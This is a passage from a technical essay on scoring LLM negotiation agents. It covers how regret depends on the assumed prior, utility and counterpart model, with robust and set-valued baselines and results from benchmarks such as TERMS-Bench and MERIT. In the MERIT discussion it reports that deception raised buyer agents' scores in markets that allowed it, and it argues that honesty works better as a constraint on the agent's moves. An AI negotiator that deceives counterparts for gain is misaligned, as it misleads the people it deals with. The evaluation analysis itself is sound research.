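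A mismatch between the agent's prior and the scoring prior can make a sensible agent look bad. If the prompt says that *h* is 0.5 and the evaluator scores with 0.8, an agent that cuts to 60 has a regret of 6.7 for believing its prompt. To separate this loss from bad play, let *μ* be the scoring prior, *U* the average earnings of a policy, *V* the ideal observer's average earnings, and *π*<sub>A</sub> the best policy for the agent's own prior:

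$$V(\mu)-U(\pi,\mu) = \big[V(\mu)-U(\pi_A,\mu)\big] + \big[U(\pi_A,\mu)-U(\pi,\mu)\big]$$

The first bracket is the loss from starting with a different prior. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) also measures this loss, by fixing the best policy for one prior and varying the actual prior. The second bracket compares the agent with the best policy for the agent's own prior. If the prompt gave the wrong prior, only the second bracket should count against the agent.

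### Where the verdict flips

At a bluffing rate of 0.5, the probability that a buyer who has refused 100 can pay it is *h*/(2 − *h*). The table shows how the last-round verdict depends on *h*.

| Prior *h* | Average earnings from holding at 100 | Earnings from cutting to 60 | Better move | Cost of the other move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17.6 | 60 | Cut | 42.4 |
| 0.5 | 33.3 | 60 | Cut | 26.7 |
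| 0.7 | 53.8 | 60 | Cut | 6.2 |
| 0.75 | 60 | 60 | Either | 0 |
| 0.8 | 66.7 | 60 | Hold | 6.7 |
| 0.9 | 81.8 | 60 | Hold | 21.8 |

The verdict flips at a prior of 0.75. To find the flip point in general, first find the posterior *q* at which the two moves earn the same, then undo Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{h_{flip}}{1-h_{flip}} = \frac{q}{1-q}\,\Lambda$$

Here *Λ* is again the likelihood ratio, but for all the evidence so far. In the example, *q* is 0.6 and *Λ* is 2, so the odds are 1.5 × 2 = 3, or a probability of 0.75.

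The flip point is easier to use than a verdict alone because an evaluator who thinks *h* is between 0.4 and 0.6 can call the cut correct without choosing an exact value. If the plausible values run from 0.7 to 0.8, the cut could be right or wrong, but a mistake in either direction costs less than 7.

### Why regret is convex in the prior

A policy's average earnings are a weighted average of what it earns against each type, with the prior as the weights. For a fixed policy, they are therefore linear in the prior. The ideal observer picks the best policy for each prior, so *V* is the highest of many straight lines. For two priors *μ* and *ν*, and a mixture that gives them weights *λ* and 1 − *λ*,

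$$V(\lambda\mu+(1-\lambda)\nu) = \max_{\pi}\big[\lambda U(\pi,\mu)+(1-\lambda)U(\pi,\nu)\big] \le \lambda V(\mu)+(1-\lambda)V(\nu)$$

The inequality holds because the policy on the right-hand side can differ for each prior. So *V* is convex, meaning it never rises above the straight line between any two points on its graph. Regret is *V* minus a linear function, so it is convex too.

In the two-buyer example, suppose bluffers refuse every first price above 60. Three policies are then worth considering. Asking 60 at once earns 60, asking 100 and then 60 earns 54 + 23*h*, and asking 100 twice earns 95*h*. The ideal observer chooses the first policy when *h* is below 0.26, the second when *h* is between 0.26 and 0.75, and the third when *h* is above 0.75.

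| Prior *h* | Ideal observer's average earnings | Regret of 60 at once | Regret of 100, then 60 | Regret of 100 twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60 | 0 | 3.7 | 50.5 |
| 0.3 | 60.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 32.4 |
| 0.5 | 65.5 | 5.5 | 0 | 18 |
| 0.7 | 70.1 | 10.1 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 0.8 | 76 | 16 | 3.6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 85.5 | 25.5 | 10.8 | 0 |

A policy's regret is convex in the prior, so an evaluator can bound it over a range of priors by checking the ends. If the regret is at most 5 at two priors, it is at most 5 at every mixture of them. Low regret in the middle of the range is little evidence of low regret at the ends. For example, asking 100 and then 60 has no regret at 0.5 but a regret of 18 when every buyer can pay 100. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, over all possible priors, the largest regret occurs at a prior that puts all its probability on a single type.

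Regret also has no jumps. None of the three lines is steeper than 95, so changing *h* by 0.01 changes any regret in the table by at most 0.95. But the ideal price does jump. As the prior rises past 0.75, a seller who holds after a refusal goes from being 40 away from the ideal price to matching it, and so from disagreeing with the ideal observer to agreeing. Near a flip point, distance and agreement rates can therefore change sharply when almost no money is at stake.

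The proof applies to whole policies. The cost of one move, judged after a particular history, need not be convex in the prior, because Bayes' rule is nonlinear in the prior. For example, the cost of holding is 42.4 at a prior of 0.3 and 6.2 at 0.7. If it were convex, the cost at 0.5 would be at most their average, 24.3, but it is 26.7. Multiplying each cost by the chance of a refusal removes the nonlinearity. At 0.5, three quarters of buyers refuse, and 26.7 × 0.75 × 0.9 gives the 18 in the second table.

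### When evidence outweighs the prior

As evidence accumulates, the verdict depends less on the prior because the flip point moves. Suppose each refusal is independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, and one more offer always remains. The cut is right for priors up to 0.75 after one refusal, 0.86 after two, 0.92 after three and 0.96 after four. Evaluators with priors of 0.5 and 0.8 would disagree about the cut after the first refusal and agree after the second, although their posteriors would still differ.

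If bluffers never back down, however, the flip point stays at 0.75, and the two evaluators would still disagree after ten rounds.

A wrong prior matters less over a long sequence of decisions. In *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021) describe the usual argument that a prior needs only a "grain of truth", some tiny probability on the true situation, because Bayesian methods should eventually converge on the best policy. They object that many tasks end too soon for this to help, as when a news site gets only a few chances to recommend an article before the visitor leaves. A seller with two offers, or even ten, is in much the same position.

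A prior that is confident but wrong takes especially long to correct. *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making* (2026) gives a medical example with eight options, in which the prior puts 80% on the wrong recommendation for a particular patient. The paper splits the remaining 20% equally among the other seven, so the prior favors the wrong option over the right one by 28 to 1. If each observation favored the right option by a likelihood ratio of 2, it would take five observations to make it the more probable of the two.

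An agent may also never collect the evidence it needs to correct its prior. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) contrasts this problem with passive learning, where the prior's influence usually fades as data arrive. In the two-buyer example, a seller who believes that *h* is 0.1 will ask 60 at once, and every buyer will accept. If *h* is really 0.8, the seller loses 16 per negotiation, and the sales provide no evidence that its belief is wrong.

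The harm from a wrong prior can even grow with the number of rounds. Simchowitz and colleagues studied Thompson sampling, a method that draws one possibility at random from the posterior and acts as if it were true. They prove that the reward lost by using the wrong prior is at most

$$2H^{2}\varepsilon B$$

where *H* is the number of rounds, *B* is the largest possible gap between the average rewards of two actions, and *ε* is the total-variation distance, the biggest difference between the probabilities that the two priors give to any event. In the worst case, the loss really can grow with the square of *H*. This doesn't contradict the grain-of-truth argument, because *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* points out that the hardest cases can put less and less prior probability on the truth.

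The bound is too loose to score a short negotiation. For two rounds and priors of 0.5 and 0.8, it is 2.4*B*, more than the 2*B* that could be at stake. Computing the two-buyer loss directly gives 3.6.

### Types with zero probability

Under Bayes' rule, a type that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero. If it starts at one in a thousand instead, three independent observations, each ten times as probable under that type as under the alternatives, raise its probability to about one half.

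Suppose the scoring prior includes only limits of 60 and 100, but nine in ten of the buyers who refuse 100 can pay 80. An agent that asks 80 in the last round earns 72 on average from these buyers. The ideal observer never asks 80, however many of them it meets, and earns at most 60. The agent's regret is negative here too. To fix this, the evaluator has to add a limit of 80 to the prior, because reweighting the other two limits would not be enough.

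An evaluator can look for missing types by checking how probable the observed behaviour is under each type in the prior. If a buyer does something that none of those types would do, the prior is incomplete. The check can still miss a type, because a buyer with a limit of 80 who refuses a price of 100 looks just like a buyer with a limit of 60.

Excluding a type is reasonable when the protocol rules it out. If the prompt truthfully specifies that every buyer has a limit between 60 and 100, the ideal observer should assign zero probability to a limit of 40.

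### Changing the prior in the supply-chain study

Liang and Xu tested all nine of their models with prompts that put the probability of high demand at 0.3 or 0.7. They ran 1,080 new negotiations and compared them with 540 from the main test, where the probability was 0.5. They chose discount factors of 0.4 for the buyer and 0.9 for the seller because the equilibrium is most sensitive to the prior when the buyer is impatient.

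The benchmark depends on the prior only in the half of these negotiations that the seller opens. In those, the prior helps determine the form of the equilibrium. For example, the seller may make one offer that suits both types of buyer, or an offer that only one type will accept. The form changes at cutoffs, which Liang and Xu calculate numerically. When the buyer opens, its order reveals the demand, so the seller's prior does not affect the equilibrium.

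The models' results changed more gradually. Shares and surplus in the table are before discounting.

| Stated probability of high demand | Deals reached | Average rounds | Share of possible surplus realised | Buyer's share | Average price per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 98.1% | 2.61 | 92.7% | 44.2% | $44.01 |
| 0.5 | 99.3% | 2.63 | 95.0% | 40.2% | $45.19 |
| 0.7 | 97.8% | 2.86 | 93.6% | 37.1% | $44.99 |

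Sellers took more when they thought high demand was more likely, which Liang and Xu consider consistent with rational updating. The evidence is modest (*p* = 0.040), and the average price per unit didn't rise when the prior went from 0.5 to 0.7. Pooling the negotiations also hides whether the shift came in the seller-first negotiations, where it could follow the equilibrium, or in the buyer-first ones, where it would depart from it.

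The averages also hide a difference between providers. As the stated probability rose from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.7, the buyer's share fell from 31.1% to 28.5% to 19.2% for Google's models and from 28.1% to 23.4% to 20.1% for OpenAI's. The Qwen models showed no clear response (72.8%, 68.3% and 71.0%). They may have ignored the prior, or noticed it and not changed their offers.

The sample sizes imply that half the buyers had high demand, whatever prior the prompt stated. This constant mix helps to isolate the effect of the stated prior, but it also means that the generating prior did not match the prompt at 0.3 and 0.7. A seller that bargained perfectly for a probability of 0.7 would meet too few high-demand buyers, so its average profit would understate the quality of its decisions. To score that seller fairly, an evaluator should give its results against high-demand buyers a weight of 0.7.

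### Reporting a score over a range of priors

The same reweighting can turn one set of negotiations into a curve of the score against the prior. The evaluator measures the agent's average earnings against each type, weights these averages by each prior in turn, and subtracts the result from the ideal observer's earnings under that prior. This requires no new negotiations if the agent's instructions stay the same. If the prompt states the prior, the agent may bargain differently at each value, so the evaluator has to rerun the test, as Liang and Xu did.

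The evaluator should therefore publish each score with the three priors, the average earnings against each type, and the regret curve over the plausible range. For any concession that matters to the verdict, the evaluator should also give the flip point. With more than two types there is no single flip point, but the evaluator can report where the verdict changes along a straight line between two plausible priors.

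At a given prior, the ideal observer's earnings are the same for every model, so the difference between two models' regrets is the difference between their average earnings. If both models' policies are fixed, this difference is linear in the prior, and their ranking can reverse at most once along a straight path of priors. In the earlier table of regrets, asking 60 immediately beats asking 100 twice until *h* reaches 0.63, and loses to it from then on.

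The evaluator should put a confidence interval around the swap point, because a few unusual negotiations with a rare type can move it far. As sellers in the supply-chain test, OpenAI's models kept more of the surplus than Google's at 0.3 and 0.5. They kept less at 0.7, but the gap was under one percentage point, too small to establish that the order had changed.

Model rankings can also stay similar after a large change in the generating prior. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their synthetic prices with ones based on Amazon products, the order of eleven models changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The agents in the Amazon version also received product descriptions and market price ranges, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prior.

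## How the score depends on the assumed utility and counterpart model

Even when an evaluator has the right prior, the verdict on a concession depends on the utility the agent is assumed to maximize. Suppose that in the last round of the two-buyer example, the buyer has refused 100 and the posterior probability that it can pay 100 is two thirds. The seller can hold at 100 or cut to 60.

A seller who values money linearly compares 2/3 × 100 = 66.7 with 60, and holds.

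Now let utility be the square root of the money gained, so that each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Holding is worth 2/3 × √100 = 6.67 and cutting is worth √60 = 7.75, so this seller should concede. It should hold only if the probability is above √60/√100, or 0.775.

A seller may also care about the buyer. Suppose it adds *w* times the buyer's gain to its own. At a price of 100 the buyer gains nothing, so holding is still worth 66.7. At 60, two thirds of buyers gain 40 each, an average of 26.7 across all buyers, so cutting is worth 60 + 26.7*w*. The seller should concede if *w* is above 0.25.

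An evaluator who counts only money would assign both of these conceding sellers a regret of 6.7, although each made its best offer by its own standard.

The square-root example overstates how well risk aversion justifies conceding, because it ignores the seller's other wealth. If the seller has savings of 100 and its utility is the square root of its total wealth, the threshold falls from 0.775 to 0.64, and the seller should hold. Savings of about 41 are enough to change the decision. A firm whose agent makes thousands of small sales has even less reason to fear losing one, so linear utility is usually the better assumption for a business.

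### Other things a seller may value

The table applies the same calculation to several other goals.

| What the seller values | Probability of the high limit above which it should hold | Best price at 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.60 | 100 |
| Square root of money | 0.775 | 60 |
| Money plus half the buyer's gain | 0.75 | 60 |
| Money, minus 0.3 for each unit of difference between the two gains | 0.72 | 60 |
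| Money, with another buyer ready to pay 30 if this one refuses | 0.43 | 100 |
| Money, with later business worth 40 that depends on this sale | 0.71 | 60 |

A seller with a fallback risks less by holding, while one who expects later business loses more if the sale fails. But the choice of utility matters only when the posterior is in the middle of its range. At a posterior of 0.29 every seller in the table should cut, and at 0.9 all of them should hold.

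Zhang and colleagues built a version of TERMS-Bench in which a merchant carries its cash from one negotiation to the next, pays running costs for every period and every round, and goes bankrupt if its balance drops below zero. The five strongest models survived every session and finished with $380 to $443 on average, while GPT-4o-mini went bankrupt in half of its sessions. A merchant that is one failed deal from bankruptcy can have good reason to concede even if it cares only about money. At a posterior of 0.67, it should cut its price to 60 if its future profits are worth more than 20.

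In another version, they scored merchants on total profit from orders of 1 to 50 units, so large orders counted for more. An agent that takes 90% of the surplus on a single unit and 50% on an order of 50 similar units averages 70% per negotiation but earns 51% of the available money. The ranking of the models stayed largely the same. Claude Opus 4.6 missed 29% of the feasible profit, the best fixed-percentage rule missed 50%, and GPT-4o-mini missed 80%.

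Delay can also reduce the value of a gain in different ways. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) treats the discount function as one of the most important parts of any model that links preferences to behaviour. With a constant discount factor, a seller that would rather wait one round for 80 than take 60 has the same preference however far off the choice is. This can change if the seller instead divides a gain *t* rounds away by 1 + *t*/2. Five rounds ahead, it plans to wait for the 80, which is then worth 20 to it, while the 60 is worth 17.1. When the time comes, it takes the 60, because 80 a round later is worth only 53.3. An evaluator who assumes a constant factor could mistake this change of mind for surrender to pressure.

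Honesty works better as a limit on the agent's moves than as a term in its utility. If lying lowers the agent's utility by 10, the agent will lie whenever the lie gains it more than 10. An evaluator who wants an honest agent can instead exclude every policy that contains a false statement. The ideal observer may still keep asking for 100, but it can't claim that the item cost 100 when it didn't. An honest agent then loses no points for missing sales that a lie would have won.

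### Whose utility counts

An agent that bargains for someone should normally be scored on that person's utility. A utility inferred from the model's own behaviour can help explain its concessions, but it is a poor standard because almost any concession can be justified by some utility. For example, if a seller is assumed not to care about money, no price it accepts counts as a mistake.

A marketplace operator might value both sides' gains equally, giving the buyer's gain a weight of 1. Holding at 100 is then never better than cutting to 60. But giving the item away creates the same total gain as selling it for 60. Total surplus can therefore be used to detect missed deals and wasted time, but not to score the price.

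Instructions often leave the goal open. Zhang and colleagues, for example, give the agent a reservation price as a hard limit, don't otherwise specify how it should negotiate, and score it on the average money it gains. If a model gives some weight to the other side's interests by default, its low score reflects a difference in goals that better reasoning wouldn't fix, though the difference still matters to a user who wanted the money.

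The simplest remedy is to state the utility in the prompt. For past negotiations, an evaluator can report the regret under each plausible utility and call an offer a mistake only if it does badly under all of them. Asking 80 in the last round is such a mistake, since it is worse than asking 100 for every seller in the table.

### Fitting the utility to people's choices

Another approach is to estimate the utility from people's judgments, as *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) does for buyers. The study's 180 crowd workers, 20 for each of nine products, were each given 20 pairs of negotiation transcripts and picked the negotiation in each pair that was better for the buyer. In half of the pairs the buyer got the same product both times, and in the other half the products differed.

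The resulting score, MERIT, has three terms:

$$1.01\,\frac{B-p}{B-C} + 0.88\,\frac{I-p}{I-C} + 1.10\,A$$

Here *p* is the price paid, *B* is the most the buyer would pay, *C* is the seller's cost and *I* is the seller's first asking price. *A* measures how similar the purchase is to the product the buyer wanted, and equals 1 if they are the same. The maximum score is 3, and a failed negotiation scores 0.

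Oh and colleagues chose the weights with a Bradley-Terry model, in which the log-odds of preferring one negotiation to another equal the difference between their scores. They measured the fit by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. MERIT reached 0.80 and profit alone reached 0.68. Some of this advantage is expected, since profit doesn't reflect which product the buyer got.

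MERIT gives a buyer a strong reason to concede. Suppose a camera costs the seller $400, the seller first asks for $550, and the buyer would pay up to $500. Buying at $450 scores 2.20. Buying at $500 gains the buyer nothing, but it still scores 1.40. If the seller offers $500, and the buyer can either accept or make a final bid of $450, a buyer who cares only about money should bid if there is any chance of success. A buyer who maximises MERIT should bid only if the chance is above 64%.

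The survey can't support this large reward for agreement, because the workers compared completed purchases. Oh and colleagues assumed the score of 0 for failure. Adding the same number to the score of every purchase would leave the workers' predicted choices unchanged but alter how much risk of failure a buyer should accept. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves more generally that, in tasks that can end early in success or failure, two reward functions that differ by a constant can predict identical preferences and still call for different behaviour.

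The next table shows their single-product results for two buyers facing a DeepSeek-v3.2 seller. The fixed schedule raises the buyer's bid in equal steps from 50% to 100% of its budget, and the MERIT prompt gives the buyer the formula as a private goal.

| Buyer | Method | MERIT | Deal rate | Average profit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Ordinary prompt | 1.85 | 99.6% | $22.50 |
| GPT-5.1 | Fixed schedule | 1.42 | 50.4% | $25.10 |
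| GPT-5.1 | MERIT prompt | 2.03 | 99.1% | $30.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Ordinary prompt | 1.46 | 99.8% | $6.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Fixed schedule | 1.86 | 67.1% | $40.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | MERIT prompt | 1.78 | 99.8% | $19.60 |

The MERIT prompt beat the ordinary prompt on both MERIT score and profit. But for GPT-5.1, the ordinary prompt scored well above the fixed schedule on MERIT while earning slightly less profit. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the fixed schedule earned twice as much profit as the MERIT prompt, though their MERIT scores were close.

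It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from a change of goal. The MERIT formula contains the seller's cost, so a buyer who uses it has to estimate that cost. When Oh and colleagues told GPT-4o only to think about the seller's hidden costs and likely reactions, its MERIT score against Gemini-1.5-Pro rose from 1.12 to 1.64, compared with 1.61 under the MERIT prompt. The formula may have helped mainly by improving the buyer's model of the seller.

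MERIT has no term for honesty, although eight of the nine market settings in the benchmark allow deception. Oh and colleagues report that deception raised the average score by 0.10 and the deal rate by 10.62 percentage points. But in their results, these are exactly the differences between deceptive markets with several products and deceptive markets with one. With a single product, the score was only 0.07 higher and the deal rate 0.2 percentage points higher in the market that allowed deception than in the one that did not.

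### One limit or a new one each round

The assumed counterpart model can change the ideal path even when the prior and the utility stay the same. Suppose a seller can make two offers, delay doesn't reduce payoffs, and the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the buyer's limit stays the same, the best prices are 2/3 and then 1/3, as shown earlier by backward induction.

If the buyer draws a new limit before each offer, a refusal says nothing about the next limit. This could happen if each offer goes to a different customer. The last round is then the same as having a single offer, with a best price of 1/2 and average earnings of 1/4. A first price of *p* sells with probability 1 − *p*, and otherwise leaves the seller with a last round worth 1/4:

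$$p(1-p) + \tfrac{1}{4}\,p$$

The derivative, 1 − 2*p* + 1/4, is zero at *p* = 5/8, so the best prices are 0.625 and then 0.5. Baarslag and colleagues found the same prices for a seller who learns nothing from refusals.

| Prices | Average earnings if the buyer keeps one limit | Average earnings if the buyer draws a new limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3, then 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.370 |
| 0.625, then 0.5 | 0.297 | 0.391 |

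A seller that cuts from 2/3 to 1/3 looks too generous if the evaluator assumes the buyer's limit is redrawn for each offer, and one that cuts from 0.625 to 0.5 looks too stubborn if the evaluator assumes the limit stays the same. Baarslag and colleagues also show how a fallback changes the optimal prices. If the seller gets *r* when both offers fail, the prices against redrawn limits become (5 + 2*r* + *r*²)/8 and (1 + *r*)/2. With a fallback of 0.2, they are 0.68 and 0.6.

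### Counterparts that react to concessions

A counterpart may also respond to how the agent concedes. In TERMS-Bench, the simulator treats an agent as rigid if its latest concession was less than 10% of the public price range. Rigidity raises or lowers the odds that the counterpart will accept, depending on the counterpart's stance. In the benchmark's mildest setting, an offer that would otherwise have a 50% chance of acceptance has a 60% chance if a rigid agent makes it to a conciliatory counterpart, 50% with a neutral one and 38% with an aggressive one. In the harshest setting, the chance with an aggressive counterpart is 23%.

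Large concessions can also hurt the agent, because some counterparts respond by conceding less. A neutral counterpart of medium urgency normally gives up about 26% of the remaining distance to its limit in each round. If the agent has recently conceded 10% of the price range per round, this falls to 17% in one of the more reactive settings and 12% in the harshest. Zhang and colleagues conclude that firmness works best against conciliatory counterparts, while measured concessions work better against aggressive ones.

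A person might answer one concession with another, and a strategic buyer might refuse an offer only because it expects a price cut. An evaluator who assumes the wrong counterpart model can penalise an agent for adapting correctly to the counterpart it faced.

### Why one path can't identify the error

Suppose the evaluator assumes that 80% of buyers can pay 100, that half of those buyers bluff by refusing it in the first round, and that the seller values only money. The ideal observer then asks 100 twice. An agent that asks 100 and then 60 has a regret of 3.6, but its path is optimal under every combination in this table.

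| Share of buyers who can pay 100 | Bluffing rate | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | Money |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | Money |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | Square root of money |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | Money plus half the buyer's gain |

The agent may have started with too low an estimate of the buyer's limit, underestimated bluffing, disliked risk or cared about the buyer. Even a longer sequence of offers may not be enough to tell which assumptions are right. For example, asking 0.625 and then 0.5 is the best strategy if the buyer's limit is redrawn between 0 and 1 each round, but it is also the best strategy if the buyer has a single limit between 0 and 0.75 and the seller gets 0.375 without a deal.

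The same problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's preferences from its actions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes the method as inverting a model of how the agent plans. If several sets of preferences fit the actions, a common response is to add assumptions until only one remains. An evaluator who assumes that the agent wants only money gets a definite answer this way, but the data alone don't support it. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either, according to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017).

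*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies which preferences are indistinguishable under several common planning models, and which errors in those models are harmless. It concludes that researchers can't realistically remove all the ambiguity except perhaps in very narrow domains. A bargaining simulator is fairly narrow, since the evaluator controls the counterpart and can repeat the same situation, changing one thing.

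### Tests that separate the explanations

Each explanation in the last table predicts a different response to a change in the test. An agent whose prior was too low should hold its price once it is told in the prompt that 80% of buyers can pay 100, and an agent that underestimated bluffing should hold its price once it is told the bluffing rate.

The evaluator can separate risk aversion from concern for the buyer by removing the buyer and offering the agent a choice between a certain 60 and a two-thirds chance of 100. The square-root agent should take the 60. The agent that gives weight to the buyer's gain should take the gamble, because nobody else benefits from the lower amount.

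These tests work only if the model treats the numbers in the prompt as true and uses them. The Qwen models in Liang and Xu's study showed no clear response to a stated prior, so the evaluator should also ask for the agent's probabilities in a separate conversation. If an agent reports a posterior of 0.67 and still cuts to 60, a wrong belief is less likely to explain the cut.

Varying the stakes helps to measure risk aversion, but multiplying every price by ten may not, because an agent that applies the square root to each sale separately has a threshold of 0.775 at any scale. Keeping the two-thirds chance of 100 and varying the certain amount is more informative. A seller who values money linearly switches to the certain amount at 66.7, and the square-root seller switches at 44.4. Measuring patience requires a choice between payments at different times.

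Zhang and colleagues gave the agent more information in steps, starting with the equations that govern the counterpart, then adding the counterpart's family, its urgency and stance, and finally its limit. Without messages from the counterpart, GPT-5's share of the surplus rose from 56% with no extra information to 64% with everything except the limit, and then to 97% with the limit. These results count against generosity as the main reason for GPT-5's low share without the extra information, because a generous agent wouldn't take nearly everything once it knew how much it could get. They don't rule out risk aversion, since revealing the limit also removes most of the risk.

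GPT-4o-mini took only about 18% of the surplus even when it knew its counterpart's limit and reported it almost perfectly, so a wrong belief about the limit can't explain its result. One TERMS-Bench transcript suggests another cause. As a seller with a limit of 30.9, facing a buyer who could pay 51.6, GPT-4o-mini asked for 90 and walked out after a single counter-offer. Neither side had a fallback and there was no penalty for delay, so walking out was a mistake whether the seller cared about money, risk or the buyer.

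## Baselines that allow for a set of priors

GPT-4o-mini's walk-out was a mistake whatever its utility. An evaluator who can't justify a single prior can likewise look for verdicts that hold under every defensible prior.

Suppose the evaluator in the two-buyer example has records of 40 past buyers, of whom 26 could pay 100. The best estimate of *h* is 0.65, but the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.8. Half of the buyers who can pay 100 bluff. The current buyer has refused 100 and one round is left, so the posterior probability that it can pay 100 is between about 1/3 and 2/3.

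The evaluator can build a robust baseline, which selects one policy that does tolerably well whichever prior is right, or a set-valued baseline, which accepts every move that is best under at least one prior in the set.

| Last price | Average earnings if *h* is 0.5 | Average earnings if *h* is 0.8 | Worst-case regret | Best under some prior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 6.7 | Yes |
| 100 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 26.7 | Yes |
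| 80 | 26.7 | 53.3 | 33.3 | No |

### Choosing one robust price

The oldest robust criterion is maximin, which selects the policy with the highest worst-case earnings. Here that policy is a price of 60, because it earns 60 under every prior, while a price of 100 may earn only 33.3.

Maximin can be too cautious. Suppose low-limit buyers could pay only 34. A maximin seller would still cut its price, since 34 is more than 33.3, and would give up as much as 32.7 to gain at most 0.7. *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (2013) illustrates the same problem with a choice in which the maximin option can gain at most 0.1 over its rival.

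Minimax regret avoids this by comparing each policy with the best one for the same prior. If *M* is the set of priors, the seller chooses the policy *π* with the smallest value of

$$\max_{\mu \in M}\,\big[V(\mu)-U(\pi,\mu)\big]$$

where *V* is the ideal observer's average earnings and *U* the policy's. With a low limit of 34, this seller holds at 100. With the original limit of 60 it concedes, because conceding loses at most 6.7 and holding may lose 26.7. Hyafil and Boutilier consider minimax regret the most natural criterion when nobody can put probabilities on the other side's type, and they define an equilibrium in which every party uses it.

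A seller can lower its worst-case regret further by randomising. If it holds with probability *q*, its expected regret is 26.7*q* when *h* is 0.5 and 6.7(1 − *q*) when *h* is 0.8. These are equal when *q* is 0.2, which gives a worst-case regret of 5.3. The evaluator can't identify this policy from a single transcript and has to sample the model's next move repeatedly.

A third criterion, the maximin ratio, maximises the worst-case share of the ideal observer's earnings. The best policy under it is to hold with probability 0.18, which guarantees a share of 92%, compared with 90% for conceding every time. The three criteria therefore lead to similar policies in this example, but often to different ones when the set of priors is wider.

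### Accepting every defensible price

Decision theorists call a set of probability distributions like this one a credal set. *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (2022) attributes the best-known set-valued rule, E-admissibility, to the philosopher Isaac Levi. Under this rule, an option is acceptable if it maximises expected utility for at least one distribution in the set. Prices of 60 and 100 are both acceptable, since 60 is best for *h* up to 0.75 and 100 is best above that. A price of 80 is not acceptable because it isn't best under any prior.

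Peter Walley's rule, maximality, is more lenient than E-admissibility. It rejects an option only if some single alternative is better under every prior. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) points out that every E-admissible option is also maximal, but the reverse doesn't hold. According to *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld* (2021), the two rules agree when the set contains just one prior.

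Maximality and E-admissibility can classify a hedge differently. Suppose the seller could offer the item without its accessories for 47, which either buyer would pay, and a buyer with the high limit would add 21 for the accessories. This earns 57.5 on average if *h* is 0.5 and 63.8 if *h* is 0.8. The hedge is not E-admissible, because at every value of *h*, either a price of 60 or a price of 100 earns more. It is still maximal, because neither price is always better. 60 earns less than the hedge when *h* is 0.8, and 100 earns less when *h* is 0.5.

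The hedge also has a worst-case regret of 6, lower than either price's. *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* describes a similar case as a weakness of Levi's rule, because the rule rejects a hedge that looks like the reasonable choice.

A seller who randomises, holding at 100 one time in five and otherwise asking 60, earns 54.7 if *h* is 0.5 and 61.3 if *h* is 0.8. That beats the hedge under every prior in the set, so maximality rejects the hedge too once mixtures are allowed. Levi's rule therefore looks too strict mainly for an agent that can't or won't randomise. *Archimedean Choice Functions* (De Bock, 2020) gives a separate set of axioms for each rule, so an evaluator has to choose between the rules by judging their axioms.

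*Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* also reports Gärdenfors and Sahlin's objection that adding an option can make a previously inadmissible one admissible. This can't happen under E-admissibility alone, because an option that isn't the best of three under any prior in the set won't become the best when a fourth is added.

Minimax regret does have this problem, since an option that the seller won't take can change its choice between the others. Suppose the seller could take a bet instead of selling, and the bet pays 190 if the buyer's limit is 100 and loses 95 otherwise. If *h*, the probability that the limit is 100, is 1/3, the bet earns nothing on average. If *h* is 2/3, it earns 95. Adding the bet raises the worst-case regret of conceding to 35 and that of holding to 28.3, and the bet's own worst-case regret is 60. A seller that must choose one of the three now holds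 at 100 because of a bet that it won't take. The evaluator should therefore compare the agent only with moves that the protocol allows.

### Checking the corners

A set of priors usually contains infinitely many, but the evaluator can find the worst-case regret from a few of them. Suppose every prior in the set is a weighted average of the corner priors *μ*<sub>1</sub> to *μ*<sub>m</sub>, with weights *λ*<sub>j</sub>. A policy's regret *R* is convex in the prior, as shown earlier, so

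$$R\Big(\sum_j \lambda_j\mu_j\Big) \le \sum_j \lambda_j R(\mu_j) \le \max_j R(\mu_j)$$

No prior in the set gives higher regret than the worst corner prior, so checking the corners is enough. After a refusal, the evaluator can check the posteriors the same way, because Bayes' rule turns the corner priors into the corners of the updated set.

Suppose a buyer's limit may be 60, 80 or 100, the seller can make only one offer, and a prior is defensible if it gives each limit a probability of at least 0.2. The set of defensible priors is then a triangle, and each corner gives a probability of 0.6 to one limit and 0.2 to each of the other two.

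| Price | Regret if 60 is the likeliest limit | Regret if 80 is the likeliest | Regret if 100 is the likeliest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 80 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 40 | 44 | 4 |

The best fixed price by minimax regret is 60, which never loses more than 4.

The smallest regret is harder to find because it may occur at a prior inside the set. In the earlier example, the regret from asking 80 is 33.3 at one end of the range and 13.3 at the other, but only 12 when *h* is 0.75. To test whether an option is E-admissible, the evaluator can solve a linear program to search for a prior in the set under which no alternative does better. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* suggests first eliminating the options that fail maximality and then running the program on the rest.

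### Intervals and partial rankings

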